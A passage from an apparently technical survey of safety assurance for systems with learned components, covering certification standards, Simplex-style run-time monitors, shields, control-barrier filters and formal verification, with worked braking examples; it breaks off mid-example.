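Without a good measure of coverage, developers fall back on the network's score on images kept out of training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that the same training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on the test but behave differently in use. Such a procedure is underspecified, because the data and the loss function don't determine which of these models developers will get.

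Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the images in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks unless the team takes care to prevent it. Suppose both networks find 93% of the 10,000 pedestrians in the same set of test images. Each misses 700, but not necessarily the same 700. If the test images contain no snow, the score does not measure how well either network works in snow. One network may rely on the outline of a body and the other on the contrast between dark legs and a pale road. Both cues work in clear weather, so the score does not show which cue a network uses.

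*Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) summarises two medical cases that D'Amour and colleagues studied. Systems for diagnosing skin cancer did not generalise to skin tones that were rare in the training data, and systems for detecting diabetic eye disease did not generalise to unfamiliar imaging equipment. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues add that researchers found most failures of this type only after running stress tests on new kinds of data. Companies generally don't run such tests, because collecting and labelling the data is expensive.

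Automatic test generation does little to make learned models easier to test. Testers of ordinary software often look for rare failures by fuzzing, generating huge numbers of unusual inputs from a well-defined range. But a random grid of pixels almost never looks like a plausible street. To generate test images that cover the real variety of streets, a tester would need an accurate model of that variety. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues consider building such a model as hard as training a network that generalises perfectly.

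Underspecification isn't unique to machine learning, since two programmers working from one specification write different programs that pass the same tests. But a reviewer can compare the two programs, find where they differ, and decide which version the requirement supports, which nobody can do with two networks of a million parameters each. Safety evidence therefore applies only to the particular trained network it was gathered for, and a second network trained on the same data, with the same score, is a new component.

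### What the standards require

Aviation authorities generally judge airborne software against the standard DO-178C, which grades it from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Developers write high-level requirements and refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. Reviewers trace each step in both directions. Testers derive their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. The tests must reach every statement at level C, every outcome of every decision at level B, and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) at level A. If some code remains unexercised, the team has to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

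On paper, a learned model can meet many of the requirements for safety-critical software. The code that runs a network is a short routine for multiplying and adding. Its low-level requirements are simple, and a test with one image executes nearly all of it. The difficulty is in connecting the requirement "detect pedestrians" to the network's parameters. A proper low-level requirement would be detailed enough for someone to write down the parameters from it. No one can write such a requirement, so an algorithm fits the parameters to data. A reviewer can therefore trace "detect pedestrians" only as far as a file of millions of numbers, and cannot trace any one of those numbers back to the requirement.

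ISO 26262 is the corresponding standard for the electronics and software of road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily the driver could control it. These ratings determine a grade from A to D, where D is the strictest, and the recommended methods depend on the grade. For grade D they include MC/DC. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2022) explains that the standard follows a "V-model", in which the team works down from system requirements to components, then back up by checking the components and finally the assembled system. This assumes that the team knows the requirements from the start and can divide them among the components. A pedestrian detector has no complete requirement of its own to check against, so the component check is weak.

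ISO 26262 also concentrates on hazards from malfunctions. A network that misses a child in a Halloween costume has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, since it did every calculation correctly. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers functions that cause harm because they don't perform well enough. Aviation has also been working on a supplement, and *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) refers to the SAE G-34 committee's progress on AS6983, an airworthiness standard for systems that use AI.

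Security evaluators face a similar difficulty. Under an international scheme called the Common Criteria, an accredited laboratory checks a product such as a firewall against published requirements before governments buy it. Patel (2026), a former evaluator, argues in the preprint *SoK* that the scheme in its current form depends on being able to list what a product does. For example, a vendor might claim that a device supports twelve cipher suites (sets of encryption methods). The evaluator tests each suite separately, and if only nine work, the claim is false.

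A learned component has no such list. Patel points out that its behaviour is a learned function, that its version changes whenever its parameters do, and that its typical failures are discovered rather than identified from a specification. Patel is also unsure what a security requirement for a classifier should specify. This is one practitioner's reasoning, from a single paragraph about open problems, and it includes no evaluation of a learned product. Still, it closely matches the difficulty with DO-178C, where the test procedure also depends on someone being able to write down the correct behaviour item by item.

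### Designs that confine the learned model

Designers who accept these arguments usually still want a camera, and interpreting its images requires a learned model. So they try to limit what can go wrong when the model is wrong.

Designers often use learning only for perception. The network turns images into a short list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed, and hand-written code decides how to respond. Engineers can test the decision code thoroughly because they can make up any list of objects and work out the correct response. Sifakis and Harel call the result "relative verification", which means verifying the hand-written parts on the assumption that the learned parts are correct. They acknowledge that someone has to define what "correct" means for a learned part, presumably as a statement about probabilities.

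The braking decision shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose the designer adds a fourth condition, so that the rule becomes "(closing AND near AND pedestrian) OR driver_brake", and the network sets the value of "pedestrian". Five tests now achieve MC/DC. They show that the decision responds properly to the network's output, but not whether that output is right. If the network misses a child and the driver does not brake, the fully verified code will meet its requirement and leave the brakes off.

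Designers also isolate the critical code from everything else on the computer. The operating system gives it a separate area of memory and a guaranteed share of processor time, so a network that crashes, runs too long or writes to the wrong address can't delay or corrupt the braking program. Isolation also saves a lot of work, because both standards require any software that could disturb the brakes to have evidence as strong as that for the brakes themselves. An isolated network that only suggests a more comfortable route can have a lower grade. However, isolation doesn't protect against a wrong answer that the network sends on time through the proper channel.

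A narrow interface can catch a few of those wrong answers. The designer wraps the model in a small program that passes on only certain messages, in a fixed format. For example, it might accept a distance only if the value lies between 0 and 200 metres, is less than a tenth of a second old, and is physically reachable from the previous value. If a message fails these checks, the procedural code treats the camera as unavailable and slows the vehicle. The checks still miss mistakes that look plausible. Designers can also let the wrapper overrule the model's actions, which makes it a run-time monitor.

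Bloomfield and Rushby call the outlook behind such designs a "dependability" perspective, which seeks to minimise trust in the learned parts. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of technical notes on driverless vehicles, describes a safety argument that must establish that the required behaviour of the learned component is defined and valid, that the component behaves that way when deployed, and that it will continue to do so. Because all of this is hard to show, the notes also call for diversity and defence in depth "to reduce the trust needed for specific ML components".

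Diversity means doing a job in more than one way, and defence in depth means having further protection in case the first fails. Suppose hand-written radar code already brakes for any large solid object in the lane. The camera network matters for safety mainly when the radar misses something, so the designer needs only a weaker claim about the network's reliability. How much weaker depends on whether the radar and the camera tend to fail in the same situations.

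### What practitioners do

Serban and Visser (2021), in *Adapting Software Architectures to Machine Learning Challenges*, studied how people design software around learned components. They reviewed 42 articles, interviewed practitioners at ten organisations and surveyed 48 software architects. One of the twenty problems they identified was distinguishing failures of a learned component from failures in the rest of the program. The architects' most common answer was to separate the ordinary program logic from the learned components, and the second most common was to use standard interfaces between the two. To stop errors from spreading, the architects most often put learning and data handling in independent modules.

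Practitioners isolate and wrap their models, but mostly for reasons other than safety. The architects named scalability and hardware limits among their main concerns. Privacy and security ranked very low, and Serban and Visser report that respondents did not regard robustness as critically important. None of the interviewees reported regulatory restrictions. They came mainly from technology companies, many of which released new versions every few weeks, so their answers are weak evidence of how a maker of flight controls would behave. The survey does show that separation is practical and that engineers find it worthwhile for maintenance alone.

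It also suggests that testing for machine learning and ordinary software testing haven't really merged. Teams that tested their models tended to test their data as well, but testing the data did not go together with ordinary software practices such as unit tests. *Software engineering for artificial intelligence and machine learning software* (Nascimento, Nguyen-Duc and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the literature from 1990 to 2019 and also found testing among the main difficulties for professionals, along with software quality and data management.

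### Weaknesses of the procedural case

Tracing code to a requirement only helps if the requirement is right. Sifakis and Harel doubt that developers of complex systems know their requirements at the outset, even when no learning is involved, because they usually build such systems by modifying older ones. They also describe a system that fails even though every component meets its requirement. Four driverless cars arrive together at a four-way stop, each gives way as the rule requires, and all four wait forever. A reviewer could trace every line of that software to the traffic rules without finding anything wrong.

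Large sets of rules are also hard to analyse. A two-line braking rule makes procedural code look easier to analyse than it would be in a complete driving program, where hundreds of rules interact. Sifakis and Harel cite an analysis that lists 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles, in nine categories. Considering these hazards in combination would mean examining 15,400 pairs and 893,200 groups of three. Sifakis and Harel conclude that the usual method of identifying each hazard in advance and designing a response to it is generally prohibitive for autonomous systems. This conclusion applies to procedural driving programs as much as to learned ones.

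Evaluators can test a conventional product because they can list its functions, but even a thorough evaluation can miss serious flaws. Patel notes that researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in products certified at high assurance levels. They defeated one certified PIN-entry device by cutting a small hole in its case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal line. The evaluators had checked the requirements on their list but had not considered this attack. Patel also observes that evaluators test each requirement separately, so combinations of features can go untested.

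These are objections to trusting procedural code too much, but they give a designer little reason to prefer a learned model, which also has unclear requirements and a vast number of interacting cases, and is harder to inspect. The more serious objection is that written rules can't perform every task the system needs. Nobody knows how to write rules that recognise a pedestrian from pixels nearly as accurately as a trained network does. People carry umbrellas, push prams, crouch behind cars and wear pumpkin costumes, and a programmer would have to anticipate how each of these looks from every angle and in every light.

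A designer can avoid the need for recognition by making the car brake for anything solid that the radar detects, but the car will then brake for harmless objects as well. If the car has to tell a person from a plastic bag, identifying the object becomes a safety-critical decision, and a network makes it. Confining learning to perception therefore keeps only the later safety-critical decisions in procedural code.

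Harel and colleagues propose "hybrid" design, in which engineers divide the problem and choose either rigorous methods or machine learning for each part. They accept that rigorous methods have not coped with complex autonomous systems, and they think this is why some developers turned to end-to-end learning. But they regard the resulting loss of trustworthiness as a major disadvantage. In a hybrid design, a neural network might read the speed-limit sign while procedural code keeps the car below the limit. The designer still lacks strong evidence for some critical steps, but can state which ones.

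Sifakis and Harel develop the proposal by sorting a vehicle's goals by time scale. Short-term goals, such as keeping a safe distance from obstacles, are usually easy to state mathematically, and engineers can meet them with established control theory. Long-term goals, such as completing the journey or saving fuel, allow plenty of time and many strategies. Medium-term goals, such as overtaking or crossing a junction, are the hardest because they combine safety requirements with uncertainty about what other people will do. Engineers could verify collision avoidance and the overtaking procedure separately, each under stated conditions, but would then have to show that the parts work together.

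Sifakis and Harel trace the layered scheme to an architecture from the American standards institute NIST, and know of no one who has fully applied it beyond modest demonstrations. The main difficulty is coordinating the layers, because a manoeuvre that requires the car to accelerate must not conflict with the layer that keeps it on its path. Harel and colleagues also see a severe lack of detailed guidelines for combining hand-written code with learned components.

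They also point out that dividing the work by situation is difficult because the system must first determine which situation the car is in. Written code could keep the car in its lane on a clean, well-marked motorway, while a road covered in sand probably calls for a learned model. But if telling the two roads apart takes a camera and a trained network, the network's output determines when the written code is in charge.

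## The case for letting a learned model act within limits enforced at run time

Designers who favour run-time limits accept that some tasks need a trained network and that testing can't support a strict safety claim about that network. They let the network control the system but base the safety claim on a monitor and a backup controller that are small enough to analyse and test by conventional means.

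The monitor's task is much easier than the network's. Judging whether a network drives well requires a test oracle for good driving, and no complete one exists. The monitor only has to check whether the backup controller could still keep the vehicle safe after the network's next action. For emergency braking, this check takes a few lines of arithmetic on a distance and a speed.

### Using a simple program to guard a complicated one

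*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct, and also have a much faster one that is too complicated to prove correct. They run the fast program, check in one pass that its output is in order, and use the output if it passes. If the output is out of order, or the fast program exceeds its time limit, the slow program sorts the list.

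A faulty program could pass the order check by returning an ordered list of the wrong items. So the fast program can access the list only through a small verified component, which can rearrange items but can't add, delete or alter them. The combined system then sorts correctly whatever the fast program does. It is usually fast, and at worst it takes little more than the time limit plus the slow program's running time.

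A vehicle is harder to guard than a list because a computer can discard a badly sorted list and start again from the original, but a car that has carried out a bad command has already moved. Engineers also often can't tell whether a single steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to judge each command by the state it leads to. The system rejects any command that might put the vehicle in a state the simple controller couldn't stabilise, and carries out all others, whether or not they are correct.

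This arrangement is the Simplex architecture. Its original purpose, described by Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, was to let factories upgrade control software without stopping production, and had nothing to do with machine learning. In one of their examples, a line manager refused an improvement that had worked in a pilot plant, because the last attempt to change the control code had halted the whole process.

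Engineers commonly protected such systems by running the same program on several computers and taking a majority vote. This doesn't help with upgrades, because if engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote them, and if they upgrade a majority, the vote can't catch bugs in the new version. Simplex instead compares the state of the plant with written limits, so the old and new programs can behave differently as long as both stay within the limits. To demonstrate this, Sha and colleagues had a computer balance a pendulum upright and invited audiences to change the control program while it ran, adding any bugs they liked. They report that the changes could improve control of the pendulum but not degrade it.

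Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other. Sha's example from regular service is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had by then been in use for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions where the older laws could keep it stable. But people wrote both controllers, and the normal one was already very good. The 777 therefore shows that the pattern suits an airliner, but it is weaker evidence that the pattern can contain a component that often goes wrong.

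### One cycle of a Simplex system

A Simplex system that guards a learned model repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. Sensors measure the state of the vehicle, such as its speed and its distance from an obstacle.
2. The learned model outputs a proposed action.
3. The monitor predicts the state that the vehicle will be in at the next check if it carries out that action.
4. If the predicted state is recoverable, the vehicle carries out the model's action.
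5. If it isn't, the backup controller takes over, and it keeps control until the vehicle is well inside the recoverable region again.

The proof that this keeps the vehicle safe is an induction. Let R be the set of recoverable states. Every state in R is safe, and the backup controller never takes the vehicle out of R once it starts there. Suppose the vehicle is in R at some check. If the monitor approves the model's action, the vehicle will be in R at the next check, because that is what the monitor has just calculated. If the monitor rejects the action, the backup controller acts and the vehicle stays in R. Either way the vehicle is in R at the next check, so a vehicle that starts in R remains there at every later check. (The prediction also has to cover the moments between checks, in case the vehicle could hit something and bounce back into an apparently safe state.)

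This proof holds whatever the learned model outputs, even if the output is random or an attacker controls the model. No amount of testing the model could support a claim that broad. The proof relies on several assumptions about the rest of the system, and the braking example shows how much each one matters.

### A braking monitor in numbers

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its backup controller takes 0.5 seconds to react, during which the car holds its speed, and then brakes at 6 m/s². The car covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres before braking and 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres while braking, so it needs about 26.3 metres to stop.

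The monitor must intervene before the gap shrinks to 26.3 metres, because the car may be both closer and faster by the next check. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the network can accelerate at 3 m/s², the car can cover 1.5 metres and reach 15.3 m/s between checks. Stopping from that speed takes 27.2 metres, so the monitor must block the acceleration unless the gap is at least 28.7 metres.

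Here is what happens if the gap is 30 metres and the network keeps accelerating:

| Time | Speed | Gap | Gap needed to allow another 0.1 s of acceleration | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 15.0 m/s | 30.0 m | 28.7 m | Allow |
| 0.1 s | 15.3 m/s | 28.5 m | 29.6 m | Brake |

The car stops about 1.3 metres short of the obstacle. A monitor that checked only the present state would have approved the acceleration at 15 m/s with a gap of 26.3 metres, because the car could still have stopped at that instant. A tenth of a second later, the car's stopping distance would have exceeded the gap by 2.4 metres, and it would have hit the obstacle at about 5 m/s.

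### Assumptions behind the guarantee

The monitor depends on accurate measurements of the vehicle and its surroundings. If the radar in the example overestimates the gap by 3 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. A designer who knows that the error never exceeds 3 metres can add 3 metres to the threshold, but no margin helps if the radar doesn't detect the obstacle at all. Perception errors of that kind are the most serious threat to the approach.

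The monitor's model of the physics must also be at least as pessimistic as reality. On a wet road the same car might brake at only 4 m/s², and stopping from 15 m/s would take 35.6 metres. If the backup controller started to brake at 28.7 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at about 7.4 m/s. The designer can assume that every road is wet, which makes the car brake about nine metres earlier than necessary on dry ones, or have the system estimate the conditions during the journey. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a monitor for uncertainty to the usual check on the system's state, and uses a more robust backup controller, so that the system can handle some physical failures as well as software faults.

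The backup controller has to work when the monitor switches to it. It may have been idle for months, so engineers need to test it regularly, along with the brakes it uses. It also needs a safe action to take. A car on an empty road can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, so its backup controller has to be able to fly the aircraft.

Finally, the switch has to happen on time. At 15 m/s, each tenth of a second of delay uses up another 1.5 metres. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) criticises existing methods of designing backup controllers because they don't set a real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous course. The learned model can also cause delays if it shares a computer with the monitor. Sha therefore wants engineers to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple component,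 and that the simple component always runs within its time limits.

These are demanding assumptions, but engineers know how to investigate most of them. They can measure braking on wet roads, bound the running time of a short program, and test the backup controller thousands of times. Nobody has comparable methods for showing that a large network will never accelerate towards a wall.

### Finding the recoverable states

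A single formula separates the recoverable states from the rest for a car braking in a straight line, but engineers have to approximate that boundary for most machines.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, did this for a pendulum that a motorised arm keeps upright. Four numbers describe the system's state, x: the angles of the arm and the pendulum, and the speeds at which those angles are changing. A table of fixed numbers, the matrix P, combines them into one "instability index", xᵀPx, which is zero when the pendulum is upright and still and grows as the state moves away from this. They used an optimisation method to find the largest region that has a constant index along its edge and lies inside the set of states from which the backup controller can recover, and scaled P so that the index equals 1 at that edge.

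The monitor hands control to the backup when the index reaches 1. It returns control to the network only when the index falls below 0.1, because the two controllers might alternate rapidly with a single threshold.

Nobody knows the exact shape of the true recoverable region, so Nesti and colleagues sampled points around the edge of their approximation, varying the parameters of the physical model by 5%. They found no point from which the backup failed to recover, though they acknowledge that sampling can't give an absolute guarantee. An approximation that is too small is safe, but it makes the monitor intervene more often than necessary.

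Other researchers use proofs instead of sampling. Yang, Islam and colleagues identify the recoverable region with barrier certificates, which are mathematical proofs that a system under a given controller never crosses a given boundary. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) describe their version of Simplex as provably correct. Such proofs apply to a real machine only to the extent that the equations they use describe it.

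### Monitor/actuator pairs and split integrity levels

Koopman and Wagner's monitor/actuator pair applies a similar idea to cars. The "actuator", in their terminology, performs the main function, such as planning a path. The monitor checks whether the actuator's behaviour is acceptable and shuts the function down if it isn't.

The basic monitor/actuator pair is fail-silent, meaning it shuts down after a fault. That is good enough for cruise control, because the driver can take over, but a driverless car that stops steering at motorway speed is not safe. Such a car has to be fail-operational, meaning it continues to provide a safe level of service after a fault. A designer can add a second pair that takes over when the first shuts down, and this second pair may only need to do something simple, such as pull over. The backup controller in a Simplex system has the same role.

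Splitting a function this way also changes how much evidence each part needs under ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard with grades called automotive safety integrity levels, which run from A to D. Under a rule called decomposition, a designer can divide one requirement between two sufficiently independent components. A grade D requirement can become one of grade C and one of grade A, two of grade B, or one of grade D and one of grade QM (quality management), which means ordinary good engineering without extra safety measures.

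The split between D and QM suits a learned model best. The network gets QM, and the monitor gets grade D, which requires full requirements tracing and the structural tests described earlier. A network with millions of parameters has little chance of meeting the grade D methods, but a short program that compares a gap with a stopping distance can. The rule sets how rigorously engineers must develop each part. It doesn't measure failure rates, so following it doesn't mean that the pair is as reliable as the combined grades suggest.

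The split is valid only if the monitor can detect every dangerous failure of the network. If the monitor checks braking but not steering, the network must still meet the whole steering requirement. The designer also has to show that a single cause is unlikely to disable both the network and the monitor, which is difficult when they share sensors. And a monitor can break without anyone noticing, because even a working one does nothing on an ordinary journey. Engineers therefore add self-tests, such as feeding the monitor a simulated hazard each time the car starts.

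Aircraft already combine components with different levels of assurance in a similar way. Sha describes a flight guidance system that is too complex to certify above level C but sends steering commands to an autopilot certified at level A. The whole flight control system still has to meet level A.

### Correcting an action without switching

In a Simplex system, the network drives until the last recoverable moment. Then control switches abruptly, and the car brakes as hard as it can. Some designers prefer to leave the network in control and change only the actions that would be unsafe.

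One way to do this is with a shield, a component generated automatically from a safety rule. Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until". A rule for a crossing might be "always, if a pedestrian is on the crossing, the vehicle stays behind the line until the pedestrian has left". The engineers also need a simplified model of the system, with a finite number of states, that lists which states each action can lead to.

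An algorithm then removes the states that break the rule. Next, it removes every state in which all the available actions could lead to a removed one, and repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. Each remaining state has at least one safe action, and the shield blocks the unsafe ones.

A delivery robot might have the rule that it must never run out of charge away from its charger. Each step uses one unit of charge, whether the robot moves or waits. If the robot is five steps from the charger with six units left, moving away would leave it six steps away with only five units, so the shield blocks that action. The robot can still wait one step or move closer. If a person or another vehicle can affect the result, the algorithm assumes they will make the worst possible move.

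The states that remain are the recoverable ones, this time found by exhaustive search. The search is the main limitation, because every new variable multiplies the number of states. Ten variables with ten values each give ten billion combinations. Engineers have to simplify the model to keep the search manageable, so the guarantee depends on whether the simplified model includes everything that matters.

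A control-barrier filter suits quantities that vary continuously, such as speed and distance. The designer chooses a function h(x) that measures how much safety margin remains in state x. It is positive when there is margin to spare and zero at the limit. In each control period the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

choose u to minimise ‖u − u_model‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here u is the action the vehicle will carry out, u_model is the action the learned model proposed, and ‖u − u_model‖ is the distance between them. dh/dt is the rate at which the margin would change under action u, and α is a positive constant set by the designer. The filter therefore picks the action closest to u_model that doesn't use up the margin too quickly.

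The condition allows the margin h to shrink quickly when it is large, but the permitted rate approaches zero as h does. If the condition always holds, h can't fall below h(0)e^(−αt), where h(0) is the starting margin and t is the elapsed time. This bound shrinks over time but never reaches zero.

For the braking car, let h be the gap minus the braking distance, v²/12, where v is the speed. (This leaves out the reaction time to keep the formula short.) If the car accelerates at a, the margin changes at a rate of −v(1 + a/6), so the condition becomes a ≤ 6(αh/v − 1). At 15 m/s with α set to 1 per second, the filter allows these accelerations:

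| Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|
| 30 m | 6 m/s² |
| 22.5 m | 3 m/s² |
| 15 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 7.5 m | −3 m/s² (moderate braking) |
| 0 m | −6 m/s² (full braking) |

If the network commands an acceleration of 3 m/s², the filter allows it until the margin drops below 22.5 metres. After that the filter reduces the acceleration smoothly and then brakes. It starts to intervene earlier than a Simplex monitor would, but much more gently. If the designer sets α to 2, the filter doesn't intervene until the margin is 11.25 metres, and it then has to correct more sharply.

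The filter has no separate backup controller, but it relies on the same ability to brake. At zero margin, full braking is the only action that satisfies the condition, so the guarantee fails if the brakes are weaker than the formula assumes. The margin h can't be the gap alone, because braking doesn't change the car's speed instantly and a fast car could reach a point where no action satisfies the condition. The designer has to find a margin for which a suitable action always exists, which is much the same problem as finding the recoverable states. Since a computer computes the action only at intervals, the filter also needs some extra margin for the time in between.

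### An aviation standard for run-time assurance

The standards body ASTM has included the pattern in F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which is mainly for uncrewed aircraft. The standard offers run-time assurance as an alternative or addition to design-time assurance. It applies to any "complex function" that developers haven't assured by accepted aviation methods, including neural networks and ordinary products such as a car component with a long service history but no aviation paperwork.

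Four kinds of component surround the complex function, and all must meet the level of assurance required by the aircraft's safety assessment. An input manager checks incoming data, for example by discarding a compass reading outside the range from 0 to 360 degrees. A safety monitor looks for signs that the aircraft will leave its safe state. A switch selects which function controls the aircraft, and one or more recovery functions act as backup controllers.

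The designer has to set two boundaries. The monitor activates a recovery function when the aircraft crosses the inner one, and the run-time assurance system has failed if the aircraft crosses the outer one. The space between them must be large enough for the recovery to work, so the designer has to add up every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, including the time to choose and start the recovery function.

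ASTM also requires designers to calculate the system's coverage, which is the overlap between the conditions that at least one recovery function can handle (D_RF) and those in which at least one monitor can detect trouble (D_M), written D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M. If a backup controller can stop a vehicle from speeds up to 20 m/s in any weather, and its monitor works at any speed except in heavy snow, the coverage is speeds up to 20 m/s without heavy snow. The designer must ensure that the system operates only within its coverage, so somebody or something has to detect heavy snow.

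The standard discourages using run-time assurance to excuse a badly designed complex function. Designers should also specify an acceptable rate of false alarms and prevent rapid switching back and forth.

In return, developers can upgrade the complex function after certification with fewer changes to the approval. This is a substantial benefit for a company that retrains its model often, which would otherwise have to rebuild much of its evidence each time. However, a published standard isn't the same as a regulator's approval, and ASTM noted in the 2021 edition that no accepted formal guidance yet existed for certifying commercial uncrewed aircraft with complex functions. NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have looked for alternatives to current methods. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* reports on one industry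 study that they sought, which applied the pattern to a notional electric aircraft with vertical take-off rather than one in service.

### Results from aircraft, a pendulum and a rover

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an aircraft taxiing system that follows the 2017 edition of the ASTM standard. Collins Aerospace and its partners built it on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform for a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and the steering follows that estimate.

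Three monitors estimate the same distance by conventional means. One adds up velocity readings from GPS, one finds the painted line with traditional image processing, and one adds up accelerations from inertial sensors. The system uses the monitor with the smallest expected error at the time. It then commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt, based on where the aircraft is and where it would come to rest if it braked. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate. It also avoids some needless halts, which are hazardous too because they leave the aircraft stationary on a runway. A further monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, which helps determine when to resume after an intervention.

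The team deliberately trained the network badly. They trained it only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, then trained it only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In the runs Cofer presents, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This is good evidence that the design can contain a realistic fault, since a real team could make the mistake of leaving afternoon shadows out of the training images. But Cofer presents only a few runs and no failure rates, and the team knew in advance what was wrong with the network.

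Cofer also asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing, the team needed three estimators, a program to choose between them and another to command the speed. This is much more than a few lines of arithmetic, but every part uses methods that engineers know how to verify, and the team generated the two programs from formal specifications with a proof of correctness.

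Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex on two physical machines, with the untrusted network and the safety software in isolated parts of the same computer. The pendulum's network has only 769 parameters and learned to balance in simulation. When an experimenter pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the monitor switched to the backup controller, which restored the balance. The monitor's calculation takes less than half a millionth of a second, but a round trip to the network takes between 0.3 and almost 4 milliseconds, which can use up nearly all of the 4-millisecond control period. So the monitor also switches when the network's output is late, regardless of its quality.

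The pendulum's monitor checks the current state but doesn't predict the next one. Nesti and colleagues say that a guarantee requires this prediction, but they left it out because computing resources were tight and their region of recoverable states was conservative. The omission never caused a failure in their experiments, which is reassuring, but this is ordinary testing evidence, and the induction proof doesn't apply to the machine they built.

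Their other machine was a small rover that drove along a 20-metre corridor. A laser scanner measured the distance to obstacles ahead and on either side, and the monitor lowered the speed limit as that distance shrank, eventually to zero. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within the scanner's 100-millisecond cycle. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's top speed to 2 m/s. The monitor limited the rover's speed near the walls, and it finished the course without a collision.

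The rover shows how hard it can be to keep the safety case independent of the network. The experimenters checked the forward limits at the rover's full speed of about 3 m/s. They made the side limits less strict because the corridor was only two metres wide and cautious limits would have stopped the rover constantly. They justified this partly on the grounds that the network can't normally command more than 1 m/s, so the safety argument relied in part on the component that the design treats as untrustworthy. The rover's safety software also depended on more trusted code than the pendulum's. The pendulum's ran on a small real-time operating system, while the rover's ran on a reduced version of Linux with a large robotics package that, according to Nesti and colleagues, sometimes behaved unexpectedly.

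Developers have also used this pattern in aircraft. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests in which onboard functions built with run-time assurance methods assessed risks and commanded manoeuvres in response to hazards. The best-known system of this type is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force uses on its F-16 fighters. It acts only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. An autopilot then takes control, performs a recovery manoeuvre, and returns control once the flight path is clear of the terrain. Engineers have adapted the system for light aircraft and drones.

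On the F-16, the monitor guards a human pilot. ASTM treats the pilot as the unassured function, because even a licensed pilot may on rare occasions be disoriented or unable to react. The system is strong evidence that a monitor can have the authority to override the pilot of a fast military aircraft, and that an air force will accept this in daily use, but it is only indirect evidence about learned models. Trained pilots rarely fly towards the ground by mistake, so the monitor seldom has to act, whereas it might have to intervene more often, and in stranger situations, with a learned autopilot. The proof holds for any behaviour of the guarded component as long as its assumptions hold, but each additional intervention is another occasion on which one of them could fail. The hazard is also unusually easy to monitor, since hills don't move and engineers can map them in advance. A monitor on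 a busy road has to use sensors to find hazards, many of which are moving.

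## The case for assuring the learned model itself

A monitor can stop a car from hitting things without making it drive well. If the network often misreads the road, the monitor keeps braking hard, and passengers arrive late or never reach their destination. A poor network also needs a more reliable monitor, because the monitor has to handle more dangerous situations.

The argument is strongest for perception. A few lines of arithmetic can check a braking decision, but no similarly simple program can check whether an image contains a pedestrian. The conventional estimators in Cofer's taxiing system can measure the distance to a centreline, but they can't detect a person. Engineers could check the perception network with another network, but they would then need evidence about that one too.

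Some designers want evidence about the network itself. They can try to prove properties of the finished network, and they can control and document the data and training that produced it.

### Proving a property of a small network

Formal verification of a network means proving that it meets a stated condition for every input in a range, whereas testing tries only some of them. An engineer gives a tool the trained network, a range for each input and a condition on the output. The tool returns "proved" if it shows that no input in the range breaks the condition, and "violated" if it finds one that does, which it reports as a counterexample. It returns "unknown" if it runs out of time or its method is too coarse to decide.

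A very small network shows how this works. Suppose it turns an urgency score x, from 0 (no hazard) to 3 (imminent collision), into a brake command y, where 1 means full braking. It has two rectified linear units (ReLUs), which are neurons that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

y = h₁ − 1.1h₂

The designers wanted the command to rise to 1 and stay there. Training came close, but produced 1.1 instead of 1.

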